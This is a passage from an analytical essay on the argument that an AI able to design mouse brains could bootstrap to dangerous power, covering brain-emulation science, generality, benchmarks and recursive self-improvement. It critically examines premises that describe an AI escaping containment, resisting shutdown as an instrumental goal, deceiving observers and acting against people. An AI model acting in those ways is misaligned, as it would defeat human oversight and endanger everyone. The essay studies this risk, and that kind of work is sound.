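# Why a human-level AI that can design mouse brains would be dangerous: the argument from bootstrapping capability

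## The argument, step by step

The argument from bootstrapping capability belongs to AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. It concerns human-level AI, which does intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Proponents hold that such an AI could bootstrap, using each capability to gain a stronger one until people could no longer stop it. The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has made the case in various forms since the 2000s.

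Suppose a company announces a human-level AI that specializes in designing mouse brains. It can produce a complete plan, down to the cells and their connections, for a brain that would run a mouse. No person or laboratory can do this, so it is unclear in what sense the AI is human-level. It is also unclear why anyone should worry about it, since a mouse brain seems harmless.

Proponents worry less about the mouse brain itself than about what else a machine must be able to do before it can design one. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the example of whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a particular brain on a computer by reproducing its cells and connections. Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, and claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Bensinger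 reasons that success usually takes knowledge and technology that could also be used for many other dangerous things, and that a plan is likelier to work if it gathers resources and removes threats along the way. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task and doesn't require malice.

### The seven premises

In full, the argument has seven premises.

1. The AI has general intelligence: it can learn and solve problems in many unrelated fields, including fields nobody built it for.
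2. General intelligence together with engineering skill is enough to design things as complex as a brain.
3. An AI that can design brains can also do the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better still (recursive self-improvement). The process could end in superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.
4. The AI can design machines at the scale of molecules, including machines that make more machines (molecular nanotechnology), and can get somebody or something to build them.
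5. The AI can get out of its containment, the technical and human barriers that should keep it from acting outside the place where its developers run it.
6. Once out, it can come to do without people, keeping up its own power, hardware and repairs.
7. It would have reason to act against people. It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people stand in the way of its instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other goal, such as resources or not being switched off.

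If all seven steps hold, an AI that can design a mouse brain is a danger to all of humanity, whatever its makers wanted it for.

The later steps of the argument depend on the AI being general, which the reader has to infer from its ability to design mouse brains. If a narrow system could design them, that inference would fail and the later steps would lose their support. Bensinger grants that in principle one might build a narrow system for tasks of comparable difficulty, such as matching good scientists across all the work of one hard science, but he very strongly expects people to find general reasoners sooner. A skeptic could point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, observes that AlphaFold outperforms people in its domain and that nobody would think it a general intelligence.

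Some critics reject the idea of generality. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Nintil quotes at length, calls "general intelligence" meaningless because he defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, which implies as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The essay replies that the argument needs only Pinker's own definition. One system can reach more goals than another in the same environment, and in that sense people are more general than monkeys. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they have no formal definition. They observe instead that people build skyscrapers and moon rockets, and that evolution cannot have put either skill into human genes. This is enough to show that generality exists, but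 it doesn't provide a way to measure how much of it a given machine has, or to tell from a test score whether premise 1 holds.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Not all seven are essential. Nintil reduces the standard case to three claims (that advanced AI is possible, that it will compete with people for resources, and that it will win) and then tests the third without its most speculative assumptions. The essay assumes that nanotechnology never gets beyond what biology already does, that the AI can barely improve itself, and that it persuades people no better than a skilled con artist. The AI still has speed, a perfect memory for all public data, and better planning, and the essay still finds plausible scenarios of serious danger. This shows that the argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or molecular machines. But the essay stipulates that someone gave the AI a harmful goal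 and that nobody restrained it, so it doesn't settle whether an AI would have such a goal or could be contained.

Proponents of the full argument have come to agree that an AI may not need to improve itself to be dangerous. A participant in the forum debate *You aren’t really engaging with the evidence against the purely theoretical canonical/classical* thinks fast self-improvement is plausible but does not rest the case on it, because an AI at the level of a human genius would probably be enough even if it could not improve itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

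The argument therefore depends on generality, escape, independence and motive, with brain design as the evidence for generality. The premises about escape and independence need adjusting. An AI doesn't need to break out if its owners connect it to the world, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Smithsonian Magazine notes that walling an AI off from the internet defeats the purpose of building it. The conclusion requires only that the AI can act in the world, with or without permission. An AI needs independence from people only if its goals require it to outlast them. One that is indifferent to its own survival could still do enormous damage before it lost power.

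Nintil accepts that dropping the two accelerating premises leaves strictly smaller risks. An AI without molecular machines would have to rely on human factories and labour, perhaps for years, and people would have time to notice and respond.

A common objection is that the argument depends on too many conditions. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) records the objection that a failure at any one of them would "negate the apocalypse". It replies that AI already does harm and that a benign machine in the wrong hands is a disaster. This is true, but harm from present systems does not show that any step in this argument will hold. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) contains a better reply. It lists several abilities and treats each as sufficient to make a misaligned AI lethal: building molecular systems with permission, building them without it, creating something smarter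 than itself on computers it has taken over, or manipulating people through any two-way channel. Blocking one of these leaves the others available. This reply works for the middle of the argument, where molecular machines and self-improvement become alternatives, but not for motive, because no route leads to the conclusion if the AI has no reason to act against people.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

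Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from the word "human-level", which is also the only source of the first half of the puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term because it could reasonably mean several different things. They compare it to chess, where nobody can name the day programs began to play at human level, though that day had clearly passed by the time a program could easily beat the world champion.

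If "human-level" means as capable as one skilled person, such as a competent neuroscientist or engineer, then a human-level AI cannot design a mouse brain. Premise 2 is therefore false for it, and the AI in the puzzle is above human level. A human-level AI in this sense could join an AI research team as one more member and might get past careless security, but it could not run a power grid and a chip factory by itself. Proponents nevertheless sometimes tell the entire story as though the AI were at this level. In the *Full Transcript* of an interview on the Bankless podcast, recorded soon after ChatGPT became popular, Yudkowsky goes from an AI that "can write the next AI" through molecular machines to the death of everyone on Earth, and calls this the disaster scenario for an AI "as smart as I am". But the AI becomes more capable during the story. A person of Yudkowsky's ability can think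 of the plan, but no person can do the engineering in it, and by then the AI is better than people at everything, including building AI.

The argument is stronger if "human-level" means that one system matches skilled people in every profession, including chemists, programmers, surgeons and lawyers. Such a system is general by definition. AI research and computer security are professions too, so this definition also strengthens the premises about self-improvement and containment. Bensinger adds that having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of their separate values. Brain design would draw on many of them. But no profession currently designs brains, so the AI would have to create a new science, which is different from practising the existing ones competently.

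A whole research community run at high speed is the strongest of the three yardsticks. Software can be copied and run fast, and Nintil's example is a hypothetical system that does any intellectual task a living person can do, a hundred times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. By this yardstick, the machine in the puzzle can be human-level, because the world's neuroscientists might well design a mouse brain given a century. Premises 2 and 3 are also most credible on this reading. The case for molecular machines and independence gains less, because faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or construction.

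Only the premise about motive is the same in all three. Yudkowsky's list includes the claim, known as orthogonality, that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal. If so, we can't tell from how capable an AI is whether its goals are good.

Bensinger doubts that AI would stop at any of these levels for long. Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year, and Bensinger expects AI for science to overtake people similarly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a Go program can play itself millions of times and get each result immediately, which has no equivalent in most sciences.

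### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is the premise about self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" and welcomed it. The paper opens, in the quotations collected on organism.earth, with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But in the longer quotation from a later book on Bookmate, Good says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

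Yudkowsky (2008) extended Good's loop to action in the physical world. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he described how an AI would have to link capabilities together, trying another path whenever one is blocked, until it could act on the world quickly and at large scale. Molecular nanotechnology was the leading candidate for the means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual definition of superintelligence and, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the most systematic treatment. The second point of *AGI Ruin* summarizes this process by claiming that a sufficiently able system with a moderately wide channel to the world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

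The reliance on nanotechnology bothered sympathetic readers early on. In *For FAI*, a 2013 forum post, a self-described newcomer complained that the physics had been "swept under the rug". *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, is more cautious. It starts from the molecular machines inside living cells and leaves open whether to call the technology nanotechnology or biotechnology. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* still defends a version of another part of the older picture, a scenario common a decade or two ago in which a small team with little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

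The mouse-brain example has no known original source. The closest published example is Bensinger's, which uses whole-brain emulation, but the link between brains and AI is much older than either. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Eth (2017) says human-level AI could be built by copying the brain's general principles, emulating a particular brain, or starting from scratch. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this link furthest, warning that such research could uncover algorithms that someone else then uses to build a dangerous AI.

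### What to ask of each premise

A premise can be true and still matter little, so it helps to ask several questions about each one. The first is whether the thing it describes is possible at all. Nature has produced both brains and molecular machines, which partly answers that question for them. But the more dramatic forms of the argument also depend on whether an engineer could go far beyond nature's versions, which is a separate question.

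People would have time to react if an AI could improve itself years before it could get anything built, but very little if both abilities arrived together.

The argument is mostly about thinking, so the cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a useful AI must carry over what it learnt on cheaper problems. An AI working against its developers would face the same expense, because its failures would use up whatever money, computing power and laboratory time it could get.

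Finally, an AI's ability may be harder to detect than its failed experiments and large purchases, which leave traces that people can investigate. A commenter in the discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* thinks people probably couldn't reliably tell from an AI's behaviour when it had passed the level of an average person, because even a slightly superhuman system would be very good at deception. The commenter thinks that telling would require advanced tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings.

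## What designing a mouse brain would take and what it would show

The company in the puzzle could truthfully say that its AI designs mouse brains if the AI had done any of several quite different things, some of which would be much better evidence of general intelligence than others.

### What "designing a mouse brain" can mean

The AI might be copying mouse brains, which would be whole-brain emulation of a mouse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides this work into scanning the brain and turning the scan into a working model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's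 style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. The model would probably make up a memory if asked about a part of the writer's childhood that isn't in the diary, while a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Emulating a brain doesn't require knowing why it works. If the scan is detailed enough and the model of each cell is accurate enough, the copy will run.

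Alternatively, the AI might build a learning system with a mouse's abilities, such as finding food, avoiding predators and coping with new surroundings. It need not contain anything that resembles a neuron. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the emulation report, says that today's language models can finish a sentence as a person would but work differently from brains, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers or muscles.

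The most demanding possibility is that the AI understands the mechanism well enough to alter it. If someone wanted a mouse that never forgot a route, the AI would know which cells and connections to change and what else those changes would disturb.

The company's plan, "down to the cells and their connections", could be a copy or an original design, and Premise 2 requires an original design. An AI that can only copy has shown that it can process images and fit models to data, but not that it can engineer anything new. So the argument needs an AI that can alter brains at will or build a mouse-like learning system from scratch. The second ability would support the premise about self-improvement more directly, since AI researchers design learning systems.

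A simple test can check whether the company is able to design brains or only copy them. Testers ask the AI for a brain that doesn't exist in nature, so that it has nothing to copy, and have it write down in advance how the animal will behave. They then compare that prediction with what the animal does.

### How far neuroscience has come

No person or laboratory is close to doing any of this for a whole mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts a mouse brain at about 70 million neurons in 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many. The summary also gives a density of about 500 million connections per cubic millimetre, which would mean more than 200 billion connections in one mouse brain if the density is similar throughout.

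The best map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* describes how more than 150 researchers at 22 institutions spent nine years on it and published the result in April 2025. They recorded the activity of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, while the animal ran on a treadmill and watched film clips. They then cut the brain into roughly 28,000 slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and used AI to trace every neuron through the stack. The map contains more than half a billion connections. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for.

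The map covers very little of the mouse's brain. Princeton puts it at about a thousandth of the full wiring, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.2% of the brain's volume, which agrees better with their own figures for the brain's size. They count about 120,000 neurons in the map and note that people have so far checked the AI's tracing of only a small fraction of them.

Members of the same project built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, an AI model that predicts how the real cortex will respond (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*). They recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films, trained a core model on all of it, and then adapted the model to individual mice with a little extra training. The twins predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and still images. One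 twin also predicted the location and type of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, although it was trained only on activity. The researchers could check these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse.

By the definitions in the emulation report, this model is a simulation. It predicts what the neurons will do, but not necessarily through the same mechanisms, and it covers only vision. But it also predicts anatomy from activity, which takes more than memorizing responses and shows that a model can learn some of the brain's structure without being trained on that structure.

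The results from 2026 mostly concern animals smaller than mice. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus, and called it the largest brain map to date. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* puts the count at about 150,000 neurons, several hundred times fewer than a mouse has. In March, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but also that its brain model came from a paper published in 2024 and that it had not released the new part, the connection to the body. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital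 twin of human* (2026) says that a Stanford project announced in November will collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, and that doubts remain about whether this is feasible or useful.

A complete map of a mouse brain now looks achievable with enough money and several years' work. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that it would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, attributes more than 95% of the total cost to this checking. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years would be enough, because new methods make neurons easier to tell apart and let AI do much of the checking. A proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that the price will approach $30 million per brain, but one of its two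 authors runs E11 Bio and so has a stake in the method. The price would also have to fall a long way, since Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of mapping a young zebrafish's brain at roughly $100 per neuron, or $7 billion for a mouse at that rate.

### Why a map would not be enough

A complete map would still not be a working brain. Andreas Tolias, who helped lead both the mapping project and the digital twin, cautions in the Princeton article that "the connectome is not necessarily the neural code". A connectome is the wiring diagram, and the same wiring can behave differently depending on the strength of each connection and the chemicals present. Electron microscopes capture very little information about either.

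Researchers would therefore like to record what the neurons do as well as how they connect. The most neurons anyone has recorded at once in a mouse is about a million, little more than 1% of its brain, and the method used is too slow to detect individual signals in many types of neuron. Electrodes are fast enough but reach only a few thousand cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording from every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult, because of physical limits on observing a living brain. They see no such limit on mapping connections, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. The gap between mapping and recording will probably persist, and researchers will have to learn to infer what neurons do from how they connect.

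There is some evidence that a model built from a small circuit's wiring can predict its activity. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons involved in a young zebrafish's eye movements and built a very simple model from that one fish's wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. But doing this for an entire brain is still an unsolved problem. Passive recordings often can't settle the details, so researchers have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

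Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Emulating a mouse brain would take an estimated one to two terabytes of memory, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms.

This matters for the argument because faster thinking does not produce missing data. If people gave the AI new recordings from thousands of experiments, much of the achievement would belong to the laboratories. If it used only existing data, it would have worked out how to infer function from structure at a scale no neuroscientist can manage, which would be strong evidence of scientific ability well beyond the human level. We can't tell from the announcement in the puzzle which of these happened, so that is one of the first things to ask.

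### Building an intelligence without understanding a brain

Altering a brain at will requires understanding it, and Steven Byrnes doubts that people will manage this for even the simplest worm in the foreseeable future. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he compares the brain to an electronic circuit that a researcher evolved by selection in 1996. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates, apparently by exploiting stray electrical effects that no engineer would have relied on. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks. He also quotes a book on the thirty-odd neurons that control part of a crustacean's stomach. According to the book, whose references Byrnes says he has not checked, decades of work have not fully explained how these neurons function, although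 their wiring is known.

But those neurons only produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary software that does the same, even if they never learn how the neurons do it. He is most confident about the neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks instincts come from. An instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and hurt it in 499 others, with no neat explanation of why it exists.

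This leads Byrnes to the odd prediction that people will find the main principles of human intelligence long before they understand everything in the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. He admits that his optimism about the neocortex is partly a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists think understanding the human brain will take centuries. He says they disagree because they have a different task in mind, which is to explain every calculation and how the cells carry it out.

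If Byrnes is right, people would build human-level AI well before anyone could redesign a mouse brain cell by cell, which makes the mouse brain a strange choice of warning sign. An AI that could do it would be far above human level in at least this field, which fits the proponents' argument. But an AI could be dangerous without being able to design a mouse brain, so the fact that no AI can do it yet is not a reason to relax. Much of the work would also go into the mouse's instincts, which don't help make anything more intelligent.

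### From a mouse's brain to a person's

Designing a mouse brain would be more worrying if the same AI could go on to design a human brain, or something better. The main reason to think it could is that mouse and human brains have much the same architecture. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes says that a small column of neocortex probably does a similar calculation in a rat and in a person. A human brain has many more columns, with suitable connections between regions and signals from deeper structures that mark some things, such as speech, as worth attention.

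One commenter thinks that what human intelligence adds to a rat's is probably easier to understand and build than the rat's intelligence itself. Natural selection had tens of millions of years to tune a rat's survival behaviours, but it cannot have tuned people for everything they learn, because they learn such varied things. On this view, someone who can design a mouse brain has already solved most of the problem of designing a human one, and the rest is largely a matter of making it bigger.

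The size of a human brain is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need one to three petabytes of memory, about a thousand times as much as a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University have already run a model with all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed, and the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells. It therefore shows that a calculation of this size can be run, but little about intelligence.

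However, more neurons do not reliably produce more intelligence. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion, about three times as many as a person. Defenders of the scaling view can reply that most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum rather than its neocortex, but they would then be conceding that the location and connections of neurons matter. Byrnes also accepts that people have many features outside the neocortex that rats lack, especially those behind human social instincts. He expects these features to be hard to understand. He thinks a developer could leave them out and still get human-level AI, although understanding them would help in building one with acceptable goals.

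The economist Robin Hanson rejects the scaling view's picture of intelligence as one general thing. Participants in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a forum thread that collects objections to worries about AI, recommend his essay "Irreducible Detail" as perhaps the best case against that picture. They read him as saying that intelligence consists of many modules, each good at its own job because somebody, or natural selection, got the details right. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, even though AI researchers might claim to have reproduced its core functions.

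If so, a mouse brain is mostly a collection of solutions to a mouse's problems, and designing one would give an engineer only a modest head start on designing a human one. As evidence, a participant in the thread notes that people who fail a logic puzzle in abstract form often solve it easily in a familiar setting, which would be surprising if they had a single all-purpose faculty for logic.

The main reply in the thread is that a general learning system could build an adult brain's modules from experience, so they don't have to be there from the start. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports a new map of the mouse's motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement, and the map fits both positions. From 547 experiments, the researchers identified 16 subregions, each with its own function and pattern of connections, but found that all of them communicate with the rest of the cortex according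 to the same wiring logic. A map of an adult brain can't show whether the specialization was learnt. To find out, researchers would have to follow the regions as they develop and test whether changing a region's inputs changes how it specializes.

Hanson's view weakens the inference from designing a mouse brain to designing a human one, but it strengthens the inference from the mouse brain to how capable the AI that designed it is. If a mouse brain consists of hundreds of unrelated solutions, an AI that can design all of them has solved hundreds of unrelated problems. If the neocortex is instead one simple algorithm repeated many times, an AI might find that algorithm without being good at much else, but it would then have most of what it needs to build a much more capable brain. The two views therefore support different parts of the proponents' argument.

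Even the participant who defends general learning accepts Hanson's point that AI improves through many mostly independent advances. This would tend to slow progress, since each advance helps with only part of the problem.

Another objection is that people owe their abilities mainly to culture. A participant in the same thread compares the human mind to software that each child acquires from other people, and says that without it we would be animals. A scaled-up mouse brain would then be like a child whom nobody had taught anything. This is plausible, and it would explain why human brains existed long before astrophysics. The objection is less reassuring about AI than about scaled-up mouse brains, because developers already train AI on a large share of what people have written. Such an AI might still lack the part of culture that people pass on by demonstration, including much of the skill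 of running a laboratory.

### From designing brains to everything else

The argument also depends on the AI being good at things unrelated to brains. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger supports this with a point similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's about moon rockets, using astrophysics and higher mathematics as examples. Whatever natural selection favoured in human brains, perhaps toolmaking or dealing with other people, turned out to work for all the sciences. Bensinger infers that the ability to do one hard science probably comes with the ability to do others.

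He adds that the human brain is poorly suited to science. People can hold only a few things in mind at once and can barely multiply two modest numbers without paper. If a brain that was never optimized for science can do this much, a machine that engineers optimize for it should be able to do more. This is a good argument that such a machine is possible, but it provides less evidence about whether a particular machine that is good at one science will be good at the others, because it relies on a single species whose members all have the same kind of brain.

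The obvious objection is that an AI that designs mouse brains could be narrow. A company could train it only on brain scans and recordings, and its only output could be more brains. Bensinger himself observes that the Go program AlphaGo, however well it reasons, can consider only sequences of board positions, not the physical world. A system that considers only arrangements of neurons would have a similar limit. It could not plan an escape because it would have no representation of computer networks or guards. The digital twin of the visual cortex is already a narrow system like this, and there is no reason to fear it.

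Bensinger replies by predicting that engineers will develop general systems first. He thinks general reasoning is easier to find, and cites how early it appeared in the history of human technology. The comparison with evolution is not very close, because an animal gets one brain for everything it has to do, whereas a company can build a separate tool for each job. AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool sometimes arrives first, at least when there are plenty of examples to learn from and a clear measure of success.

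Zanichelli and colleagues say that data sets containing both the wiring and the activity of the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is any good. To design a mouse brain, someone would therefore have to decide which experiments to run, improve the instruments, notice wrong results, and bring in chemistry or statistics as necessary. A narrow system can't do this. If an AI did all of it, Bensinger's inference is strong, because the AI must have been doing general science. If people did it and used the AI only for the last step, the AI may be no more general than AlphaFold. People could most easily do the general scientific work if the task were to copy a brain, since AI already traces neurons for them and predicts the neurons' activity.

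A small experiment in 2026 gives Bensinger some support. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) describes how Exin, a startup in San Francisco, connected Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to a living mouse for three nights. Claude received the animal's brain and muscle signals and chose, within safety limits, which images and sounds to present. Each time, it predicted the mouse's reaction, compared the prediction with what happened and revised its model of the mouse. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. Exin's chief executive says that the predictions improved every night but that individual brain events and reactions to new stimuli are still very hard to predict. The data come from one mouse and have not passed peer review.

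The result is much less impressive than the digital twin, which predicted thousands of individual neurons. But here a general system chose the experiments as well as fitting the model, and Exin did not have to build a specialized AI. If companies find it cheaper to adapt a general model than to develop a narrow one, the first AI to design a mouse brain will probably be general, even if a narrow one could in principle do it.

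### What test scores say about generality

General-purpose models already exist, so the question is how general they are. ARC-AGI-3 is one of the few tests intended to measure this. It puts an AI in small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the AI must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the Foundation published in September, reports that OpenAI's new model reached 62.7% with the standard software the Foundation uses to compare models.

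The claim that AI has knowledge but cannot learn anything truly new no longer holds, although six months earlier a skeptic could have cited this test as proof of it. The remaining gap shows that the model still fails at some things people can do. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different software, which included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. The 37-point difference between the two setups suggests that the model's generality depends partly on the software around it. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

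Progress in mathematics has gone further. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Very few people could do well on this test, so the model is far better than most people at research-level mathematics. Under standard conditions, it is still worse than most people at ARC-AGI-3, whose environments ordinary people can solve.

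This unevenness is a problem for the inference from one skill to all others. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly work out the rules of a simple game, but in March 2026 it would have been badly wrong to expect the same of an AI. An AI that designs mouse brains could likewise be poor at something a later premise depends on, such as repairing a power station, and we could not tell from its success with brains. But the gap on ARC-AGI-3 shrank so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on any particular weakness lasting long.

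Neither test resembles the work of designing a brain, because each problem is short and has a definite answer that a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, covers more fields than FrontierMath, but it also asks for answers that somebody already knows. A brain designer would have to work for months or years on a question nobody has answered, with expensive experiments and no score to measure its progress. An AI could do well on all three tests and still fail at that. It is less likely that an AI could design a brain but do badly on the tests, because carrying out such a project by itself would require it to constantly learn unfamiliar things.

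## From designing brains to designing better AI

An AI that could carry out a brain-design project from the first question to the finished animal would be an obvious choice for doing AI research. The third premise is that using it this way would set off recursive self-improvement. Part of the argument for this premise holds even if the AI has no new ideas.

### Copies, speed and hardware

It takes about thirty years to raise and train one scientist, but a company that has trained an AI of the same ability can make more by copying its file. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the machines that trained the AI could run a great many copies the day after training ended.

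Companies already work this way with less capable systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, the busiest internal platform at Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.

A developer can also run each copy faster. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of steps a second. An AI may need so many steps for one thought that it won't think millions of times faster than a person, but it isn't limited to human speed. With more hardware, the developer can also let the AI think longer about a hard question, or train a larger model with the same method.

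These advantages have limits. Copying a competent engineer ten thousand times does not produce a genius. The copies all learnt the same things, so they tend to make the same mistakes and are poor at checking each other's work. Speed also helps only with the thinking part of a project. If a project is nine tenths thinking and one tenth waiting for computers, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would finish it only about nine times faster.

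Even so, copying closes much of the gap between an AI that matches one skilled researcher and an AI that matches a research community. This part of the third premise is hard to dispute, since it relies on things companies already do with software. But it shows only that AI could match a very large and fast research community, and the argument also claims that such a community would build something much better than itself.

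### When the research improves the researcher

Economists have a standard way to study this claim, because every technology raises the question of whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. A simple version of their model fits on one line:

dA/dt = c · A^φ · E^λ

A is the quality of the AI software, conveniently measured by its efficiency. If A doubles, developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises over time, t. E is all the research effort that goes into improving the software, and c is a constant that sets the units.

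The exponent φ (phi) describes how the software's present quality affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries help with later ones, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress responds to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress per year. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.

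As long as people do the research, E depends on the number of researchers and their equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that φ has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has therefore required more and more research effort.

This changes once AI does the research, because better software then means more research effort. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so the simplest assumption is that E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ + λ), so the percentage growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). As A rises, this rate rises if φ + λ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is less than 1, though A itself still grows.

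Suppose φ = 0, so that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, and A first doubles in 12 months. With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before (2 to the power −0.2), so the second takes 10.4 months and the tenth 3.4 months. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 13.8 months and the tenth about 3.5 years. A modest change in λ can therefore turn an acceleration into a slowdown, and nobody can measure λ very precisely.

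A λ above 1 may be reasonable even though researchers duplicate work, because better software could make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. Effort would then rise faster than A, which has the same effect in the model as a higher λ.

Cunningham and colleagues call growth of the first kind "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. With λ = 1.2, this happens in the model after about 7.7 years. No real system can do this, so the exponents would have to fall at some point, and the important question is how far A would get first. In the model, progress can slow down even after an AI takes over all the research, if each improvement is sufficiently harder than the last. The model therefore contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would certainly follow once a machine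 could design better machines.

### When experiments need more computers

So far, the model assumes that research requires only thinking. In practice, AI researchers test most of their ideas by training AI models and measuring how well they perform. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments.

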